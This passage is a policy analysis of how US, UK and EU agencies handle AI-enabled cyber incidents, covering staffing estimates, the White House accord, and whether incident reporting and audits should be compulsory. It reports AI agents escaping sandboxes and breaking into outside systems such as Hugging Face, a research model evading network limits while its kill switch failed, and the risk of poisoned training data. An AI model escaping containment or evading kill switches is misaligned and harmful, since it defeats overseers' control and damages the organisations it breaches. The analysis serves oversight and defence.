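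Transformer notes that documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with recent models credit the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's work, because the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing assessments.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises another £120 million for the UK institute and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in the country's infrastructure. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that this centre will be part of the National Cyber Security Centre. The Budget also includes £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents. None of the other bodies covered here has a unit with quite that job.

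The EU has the opposite problem, with strong powers but few people to use them. Since 2 August 2026, 12 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and seek fines. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 people when those powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

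The EU AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in compliance, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has argued that the safety and compliance units alone need at least 200 people, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Even if every new post went to those two units, they would have 110 people.

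The office has at least started using its powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Some were about outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are inadequate. With so few staff, it could do that properly for only a handful of developers, and Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI also wants it to concentrate on a handful.

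| Body | Size | What it does best | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | 2,389 staff in December 2025; more than 200 added by November 2026 | Helping victims and reaching operators | Experienced staff; power over AI developers |
| CAISI | $10 million a year, plus a loan | Testing models | Legal authority; a permanent head |
| UK AI Security Institute | Roughly $80–90 million a year, with £120 million more promised | Testing models | Direct regulatory powers |
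| UK National Cyber Security Centre | Supported 429 incidents in the year to August 2025 | Handling serious incidents | A view inside AI developers |
| EU AI Office | 145 staff, about half in safety and compliance | Demanding records and access | Enough staff; a role in helping victims |

No single body has everything on the list. The UK comes closest because its AI institute works with its cyber security centre, but neither can compel a developer to hand over records.

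### The White House task force

President Trump announced a new coordinating group, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) names its four leaders: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. Their job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and civil society groups.

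CISA has the main responsibility for helping a power company or a hospital after a cyberattack, but it isn't one of those four offices. The White House left it out of its public discussion of the task force and doesn't appear to have explained why. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), experts say the group could struggle in its work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

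Axios's sources said in May that CISA had also played a secondary role in the response to Anthropic's Mythos model, although Andersen joined some of the early calls. The agency is still formally a partner in the Gold Eagle clearinghouse and one of three agencies responsible for setting up the classified model tests. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, questioned whether an agency "in tatters" could do its share of the testing.

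At a meeting on 12 November, the task force discussed national standards for developers' incident reports and how to get infrastructure operators to report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Those are the right subjects, but CISA already runs the portal through which operators report, so it would make sense to include the staff who read those reports in any redesign.

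Clayton's workload is another worry. He runs the intelligence agencies, chairs the task force and has been filling in as national cyber director since Trump removed Sean Cairncross in November. Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026) reports that Trump has nominated Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to take over as cyber director. EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring* reports that the White House also plans to move its cyber teams under two security councils but gave no completion date.

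### A sharing centre and a new sector

Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre, through which companies warn each other of attacks. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the Department of Homeland Security to lead one for AI but proposed no extra spending, according to SC Media's *AI-powered cyber defenses for critical infrastructure advanced by Trump ‘action plan’*.

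Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, want such a centre to connect frontier developers with national security agencies. They worry mainly that spies might tamper with training data to make a model secretly serve them. Developers draw on many of the same public sources, so a developer that found poisoned data could warn the others to check theirs.

In summer 2026, the first developer to notice a break-in during Irregular's tests could have used the same channel to tell the others to check their network settings. A centre would have helped less with the South Korean bank attacks, because the attacker mainly used a model from DeepSeek, which would be unlikely to join a body that shares information with US intelligence.

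A more ambitious proposal is to name AI the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued for this in August (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). The sector would include models, data centres and chips. CISA would lead on its cyber security, as it already does for eight other sectors. Members could get federal help with incidents, security software and tailored intelligence, often for free.

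Supporters of treating frontier models as critical infrastructure argue that one attack could spread across several industries because so many now depend on a few models. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expects the models to gain that status eventually, perhaps within an existing sector such as information technology. He also predicts that agencies will compete to lead, since the Commerce and Treasury departments have become prominent in AI security.

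The free services are the least persuasive part of the proposal. The largest AI developers can pay for their own security, and serving them would use CISA staff needed for water companies. A named lead agency would be more useful, because a developer's on-call engineer would know whom to call during an incident. The government could name one without creating a sector.

### How many analysts CISA would need

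CISA's forecast for its incident form implies about 26,000 first reports and 19,500 updates a year, which is a reasonable guide to the work that CIRCIA, the pending reporting law, could bring.

UK figures give a rough idea of how many reports need more than a reading. The National Cyber Security Centre received 1,727 tips in the year to August 2025. It gave support in 429 cases, or 25%, and classed 204, or 12%, as nationally significant, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2025). The estimate below applies those percentages to CISA's forecast, and the hours per task are assumptions. The last column assumes that AI drafts a summary and a ranking for each report, so an analyst needs a quarter of the reading time.

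| Task | Number a year | Hours each | Total hours | Total with AI triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and check a first report | 26,000 | 1 | 26,000 | 6,500 |
| Read an update | 19,500 | 0.5 | 9,750 | 2,438 |
| Analyse a case and help the victim | 6,500 | 10 | 65,000 | 65,000 |
| Do further work on the most serious cases | 3,120 | 30 | 93,600 | 93,600 |
| Total | | | 194,350 | 167,538 |
| Analysts needed, at 1,500 hours each | | | 130 | 112 |

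A team of 130 would be only about 5% of CISA's December 2025 workforce, but if 40% of the team's posts were vacant, the rate in the 2025 memo, 78 people would be doing the work of 130. The estimate could also be too low. CIRCIA is meant to cover only substantial incidents, so a larger share of victims may need help than in the UK. If half did, CISA would need about 173 analysts.

AI triage would save only 18 posts, because analysts would spend most of their hours on serious cases rather than on reading reports. It would help much more if attackers exploited a flaw like the one in PHP and first reports to CISA rose from the usual 500 or so a week to 2,000. Without AI triage, reading them would take more than half the time of all 130 analysts, just when victims most needed help. With it, reading them would take about 15% of the smaller team's time.

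The AI could rank a serious report so low that nobody reads it closely. If that happened to 2% of the most serious cases, CISA would miss about 62 a year. Analysts could re-read a random tenth of the low-ranked reports in full for little more than the cost of one post. They would catch only about six of the 62, but that would be enough to show that the ranking needed fixing.

### The supply of auditors

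There seems to be no public count of people qualified to audit a frontier developer, but the number needed can be roughly estimated. If five developers each had two resident assessors, as US nuclear plants do, and a three-month audit by eight people every year, the work would require 20 full-time posts. Giving each developer a second, independent group would double that to 40, about the size of the EU AI Office's safety team.

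Even forty people could be hard to hire, because companies and governments are recruiting the same experts. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that experts in testing could easily earn more in the private sector. Governments also compete with each other, and at least two of the EU AI Office's staff moved to the UK institute in 2025.

Many of the best candidates have worked for the companies they would be auditing. California's new law bars people from auditing work in which they recently had a major role. Political suspicion can rule people out too. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was removed as CAISI director after four days, and Transformer reports that the administration's hostility towards Anthropic was part of the reason.

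Kratsios suggests "tours of duty", in which experts join the government temporarily. Audit teams could also have ordinary security auditors check whether a sandbox reaches the internet or an alert reaches a person, which would leave the scarce specialists free to study how the models behave.

### Operators who can't act on a warning

A good warning is of little use to a water company whose only technician is a contractor who visits weekly, because attackers as fast as some ARTEX users could take control within hours of the alert. Many small hospitals and town governments have the same problem. The Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, calls such organisations "cyber-poor" and runs a programme for those whose services protect lives. Its cyber security chief, Nick Leiserson, asked Congress for leadership on AI-enabled attacks in his testimony *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (2026).

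Existing help tends to be tools, such as the security products that Executive Order 14409 is meant to bring to rural hospitals and local utilities. The order also directs officials to look for grant money for applicants who develop AI tools that find vulnerabilities. A small utility already has more known flaws than it can fix, so it may need someone to fix them more than it needs another scanner.

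CISA's CI Fortify programme, which helps operators keep essential services running during a disruption, is closer to what they need. In April the UK Government (2026) announced £90 million over three years for cyber resilience, including for small and medium-sized businesses. That is £30 million a year for the whole country, so most firms will get advice rather than staff.

One way to provide staff would be for utilities to share engineers. If an engineer costs $150,000 a year, then $15 million, the same as CAISI's funding this year, would pay for 100. If each engineer served 20 utilities, the program could cover 2,000 utilities and give each one 75 hours a year. That is enough time to list a utility's systems, replace unsupported software and practise disconnecting the pumps from the internet. It isn't enough to watch the network at night, so the utilities would still need a monitoring service.

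### The case for spending on the basics

Some experts think governments should do more basic security work and build fewer institutions. Rocky Campione, a former chief information officer at the Department of Energy, told a panel on 2 December that agencies make attackers' work much easier by neglecting the fundamentals, MeriTalk reports. A clearinghouse for AI-found flaws would not have prevented November's nationwide halt to flights, which Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told the Senate on 2 December was caused by an improperly configured router.

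New bodies can also duplicate old ones. The US has CISA, CAISI, Gold Eagle, the NSA's AI security centre and the task force, and an AI sharing centre would give companies one more place to call. Each body needs its own managers, secure offices and cleared staff. A new one would also recruit from the small group of experts that CISA and CAISI are already struggling to hire.

The argument is strong on intake and help for victims, where filling CISA's vacant posts would achieve more than a new agency. It is weaker on what happens inside AI companies, because a hospital with perfect passwords and backups still can't tell officials that a developer's agents have left their sandbox. Campione doesn't want to spend only on the basics either, since he also proposed a fund for quick AI projects at federal agencies.

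Basic security is also harder to fund for political reasons. Moira Bergin, who works for Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee, told the same panel that politicians like spending that voters can see, and "you can't see it in a secure network". She expects the incoming Democratic majority to try to reverse agency cuts and speed up cyber security hiring. Congress could make the spending easier to defend by asking CISA to publish how many small utilities and hospitals replace unsupported systems each year.

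## Whether reporting and audits should be compulsory

Unless the law required AI developers to report, even a fully staffed CISA would depend on what they chose to tell it. Two House subcommittees considered this question on 2 December 2026, the day Bergin spoke, in a hearing called *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (House Oversight Committee, 2026). Some speakers wanted new duties for developers, while others wanted the government to use existing laws. The White House prefers a voluntary accord, which it signed with six companies in September.

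The argument for making reporting and audits compulsory needs all four of its premises: developers hold information that other people need, they have reasons to withhold or delay it, authorities could act on it, and the benefit exceeds the burden and the risk of leaks. If officials can't use the reports, for example, there is little reason to require them, however much the developers know.

### What developers know

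In late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents involving AI models, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. Most of the results weren't public, according to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026).

Many of these incidents may not be worth reporting. Few seem to have done tangible harm, and some came from tests in which staff were trying to make a model misbehave. Outsiders also found several of the serious cases themselves. Hugging Face detected the intruder in its own systems, and independent researchers found the agents' messages on public wikis.

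But outsiders usually see only part of an incident. Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had broken in, and two of the organisations that Claude entered had noticed nothing. A harmless incident can also reveal a serious fault. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model got around its network limits during training and contacted a public chatbot. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* reports that a person acknowledged the alert within 18 minutes, but the automatic kill switch then failed and the training continued for another two and a half hours. Any developer relying on a similar switch would want to know about that failure.

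### Reasons to keep quiet

A developer that admits to an incident risks lawsuits, bad press and worried investors. In September, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A company that stays silent may also look safer than a rival that reports an incident.

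The delays are consistent with this, though they don't prove it. Google confirmed its model's break-ins only after a newspaper called. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI notified an Australian agency 84 days after an OpenAI agent breached its portal. OpenAI didn't discover the breach until August, so reluctance can explain at most 40 of those days.

Developers can answer that they have published a lot without any law requiring it. On 16 September, OpenAI described six cases of worrying behaviour by its models and said it would report such cases in future. Mandatory reporting might make companies less candid, because lawyers would draft every report with lawsuits in mind.

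A weakness of voluntary reporting is that many disclosures came after someone else had exposed a problem. Requiring everyone to report would also remove the disadvantage of being the first to admit a problem. Congress could address lawyers' objections by barring the reports from lawsuits for damages, as it does with reports from plane crash investigations, while still letting victims prove the facts in other ways.

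### What officials could do with a report

The premise that authorities could act is currently the weakest, because CISA is short of staff and faces further cuts. Michael LoSapio, the nominee to run the agency, told senators on 19 November that he would have to study its needs before asking for more money, according to MeriTalk's *Trump's CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*.

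Senator Elissa Slotkin objected that the cuts would hit the programmes that warn states and utilities. She gave the example of a threat to water systems that CISA identified in July. CISA held briefings about it, including one for her own state, Michigan.

OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* makes the case for government capacity by listing things that no private company can replicate, such as classified intelligence, secure computing and the ability to coordinate with other countries. A developer looking at a suspicious account may not know that it belongs to a foreign military unit, while an intelligence agency might recognise it at once.

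Some critics worry that an agency would keep the information for its own use. Legis1, summarising a House hearing in June, reports a complaint about "zero-day hoarding", in which the government finds a flaw and keeps it secret so it can use it for surveillance. The example was EternalBlue, an exploit that the NSA held for years before it leaked and attackers used it in the worldwide WannaCry attack of 2017. Sending each developer's report to CISA as well as the intelligence agencies would reduce this danger, since CISA's job is defence.

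### Burden and leaks

EternalBlue leaked, and November's breaches at federal agencies suggest that a store of developers' reports might leak too.

For a rough comparison of the reporting burden with the leak risk, suppose for illustration that developers file 200 reports a year at $10,000 each, and that each break-in a report prevents would have cost $5 million.

| Situation | Cost of preparing reports | Expected cost of a leak | Break-ins the reports must prevent each year |
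|---|---|---|---|
| No chance of a leak | $2 million | None | 0.4 |
| 5% yearly chance of a leak that does $100 million of damage | $2 million | $5 million | 1.4 |
| Same chance, but the agency deletes technical details after each repair, cutting the damage by 80% | $2 million | $1 million | 0.6 |

Paperwork is the smaller cost in the second row, and the agency can cut the larger one by keeping less information. Even if it deleted nothing, reporting would pay for itself if about one report in 140 prevented a break-in. This estimate leaves out the cost of government staff, and nobody knows how many break-ins the reports would prevent. But a report on the internet access that OpenAI's staff saw in May could plausibly have prevented one.

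The same calculation is harder for audits. They cost more, and there is no good estimate of how many faults auditors would catch that a company's own staff had missed.

### The case for new duties

Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation told the December hearing that Congress should stop relying on the industry to regulate itself. Johnson reports that Plummer wants developers to test their most powerful models for dangerous cyber capabilities before release and report serious incidents to federal regulators. Under this proposal, independent evaluators would get enough access to check the safeguards and follow the pace of development inside the companies.

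Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology focused on reports from victims. White reports in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* that, according to Leiserson, the government might learn of incidents at private companies only "in some soda straw way" until CIRCIA takes effect. Congress could adopt either proposal alone, but they work better together because officials can learn most by matching a victim's report to a developer's records.

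Several Democrats promised investigations and new rules once their party takes control of the House in January. Representative Maxwell Frost argued that companies building models capable of such breaches must secure the systems those models run on. He said the companies could not leave gaps in those systems and then claim that the models were too powerful to control.

### The case for using existing law first

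Representative Eric Burlison, a Republican, wanted to know where existing laws were inadequate before Congress wrote new ones. He also doubted the value of a regulation that takes two or three years to develop, since the technology will have changed by then. The long wait for CIRCIA's final rule supports his concern about delay.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, argued that the break-ins "trace back to human decisions". People designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials and supervised the tests, so the law can hold them responsible if they were careless. How plausible this position is depends on what three kinds of existing law can do.

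The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors have to show the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. A person who did what OpenAI's agents did would almost certainly face charges, but nobody at OpenAI told the agents to enter Hugging Face.

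Lawyers disagree about how much this matters. Leonard Bailey, who used to run the Justice Department's cyber security unit, would not pursue a charge under the act as it stands. Elimu Kajunju of the firm Rimon Law replies that only the first company could claim not to have known what its agents might do. Kajunju's point is a fair one about carelessness, but a company can know that a break-in could happen without intending one.

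One clause of the act covers damage caused recklessly. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) suggests that it could apply to a developer that disables a model's safeguards and leaves the model a route to the internet. However, the clause requires that the person "intentionally accesses" a computer before recklessly causing damage, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the access was intentional. The article also cites a 1991 ruling that upheld the conviction of a man whose program spread by itself through university and military computers. He released the program so that it would spread, whereas OpenAI meant its agents to stay in the sandbox.

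The act fits attackers much better. Executive Order 14409 directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, which would include criminals using ARTEX. FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue those who create models in order to commit crimes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley has suggested changing the act to make developers criminally liable for their agents' hacking, a sign that he doesn't think it clearly covers them now.

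The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), where Chilson was once chief technologist, has broader powers. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A developer that told customers its tests were sealed off when they weren't might be deceiving them. To call a practice unfair, the commission has to show that it causes substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits don't outweigh it. This standard fits a leak of personal data better than the copying of another company's code.

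Ordinary negligence may be the most promising basis for a lawsuit because it doesn't require intent. A victim would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* notes that it becomes easier to argue harm was foreseeable as incidents multiply. The threat of a lawsuit could make developers more careful before anything goes wrong.

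But somebody has to sue, and Hugging Face's chief executive has said he has no plans to. A company also can't sue over a break-in it never noticed, so existing law depends partly on the kind of information that compulsory reporting would provide. Existing law also mostly applies after the harm has occurred, which is too late for an early warning.

Chilson said that if current law gives developers too little reason to avoid catastrophe, the government could create "a clearly defined duty" to take reasonable steps against grave risks. He and Plummer disagree partly about whether the incentives in current law are already too weak.

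Some Republicans have also proposed new institutions without regulatory powers. The ROOT CAUSE Act, which has a Democratic co-sponsor, would create a board within CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that the board could not make or enforce rules, and that nobody would face liability based on its findings.

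### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Basu reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start".

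On 3 December, the companies and the White House task force set the first dates for the accord's four layers of control, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Layer | What the company promises | What the accord leaves undefined | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models in training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems | How strong the controls must be | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
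| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | How much authority the team has | Formed by 31 December |
| External auditor | To have an independent auditor or evaluator check the controls and monitoring | Qualifications, independence, methods and publication | Hired by 31 December; no date for finishing an audit |
| Board committee | To have independent directors receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes problems | What the committee must do about a serious finding | The companies "aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January |

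National Law Review points out that the accord also names no agency to supervise compliance and sets no penalties. The article still argues that the design has merit, because a general requirement to have effective controls and test them may stay useful longer than detailed technical rules. That is a good argument for keeping the rules general, but Congress could also make general rules compulsory.

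The accord's clearest advantage is speed, as the companies signed it ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. They also left room for legal requirements. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the text: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

By 6 December none of the deadlines had passed, and there was little evidence of compliance. Hiring an auditor by the end of the year will be a weak test. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already given METR access for its assessment in the spring, so the promise is newer for Nvidia and xAI. A company could also sign a contract on 31 December and then show the auditor very little. It would be more informative if an auditor published a critical finding and the company fixed the problem.

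The White House may have to judge the accord before such evidence exists. Its task force has 120 days from 4 October to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The report is therefore due around 1 February, the day after the deadline for the board meetings.

The FTC, whose chair, Andrew Ferguson, attended the meeting that set the dates, could partly enforce the accord. A company might be breaking Section 5 of the FTC Act if it told customers that an independent auditor was checking its models when none was. But the commission could do little about a company that kept its promise by hiring a lenient auditor, because the accord doesn't define independence.

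### Open-weight and foreign models

Reporting and audit duties that covered only a few well-known US companies would miss many of the models that attackers use. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, and that users can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it further. One company may judge a model too dangerous to release openly while another publishes a similar one after hardly any testing. Representative Andy Ogles, a Republican, has warned that a foreign adversary could copy an American model, remove its safeguards and release it publicly (EIN Presswire).

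A company can make its models somewhat less capable of cyberattacks without being compelled to. The Chinese developer Moonshot recently removed cyberattack material from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, to make the model less useful to criminals. This cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

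Without the removal, the new model would have gained 57.5 percentage points over its predecessor. Moonshot gave up 9.5 of those points, about a sixth of the gain. This was real restraint, and it made the model less useful to customers who wanted it for defence. But the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, and anyone with the parameters can try to train the missing material back in.

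A law requiring the same removal would have achieved no more. A government could have done better only by delaying or preventing the release of the parameters, and the US has no direct way to impose either on a company in China. It could regulate American firms that host such models, but not a copy on an attacker's own machine.

This objection limits what compulsory duties can achieve but does not make them pointless. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, so defenders can learn from the leading developers' reports what open models will soon be able to do. American developers' models were also central to six of the seven main cases in 2025 and 2026, all except the South Korean bank attacks. That count is biased, because many of the cases are public only thanks to the developers' records. In a count of victims, the attackers using ARTEX with mostly Chinese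 models would probably dominate.

The duties also needn't be the same for every model. The developer of an open-weight model can test it before release and publish the results, but can't report misuse it never sees. Governments would have to rely on victims' reports, decoy computers and captured attack tools to detect that misuse.

### Where the positions really part

The three camps agree on more than they appeared to at the hearing. Frost and Chilson both blame the people who ran the tests, and the companies that signed the accord have accepted outside audits in principle. The camps disagree about what would make a developer report an incident when it has an incentive to stay silent.

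Supporters of the accord expect reputation and customers' trust to be enough without compulsion. The record so far is mixed. Anthropic searched its own files within days of OpenAI's disclosure, while Google waited for a reporter. If a developer promptly disclosed a serious incident that no outsider had noticed, that would be good evidence for the voluntary approach. A few more cases like Google's would be strong evidence against it.

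Those who prefer existing law expect fear of liability to make developers careful enough without compulsory reporting or audits. No court has yet decided how to judge intent when an AI agent breaks into a system on its own. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may show whether a careless developer can be held liable under older laws, but probably not for years. It could also show whether companies respond to lawsuits by taking more care or by keeping fewer written records.

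People also disagree about whether legislators can write a good rule in time. California's reporting law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, which supports Burlison's doubts about Congress's foresight. But legislators could correct the law's definition with a short amendment. Defining an adequate audit is much harder, so these doubts are a stronger objection to compulsory audits than to compulsory reports.

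Finally, people who doubt the government's ability to protect or use information will see less benefit in collecting it. CISA's hiring and the recent federal breaches are directly relevant to whether those doubts are justified. Public figures on how many developers' reports led to a warning, and how quickly, would also help answer that. California's first summary of incident reports may provide some of those figures.
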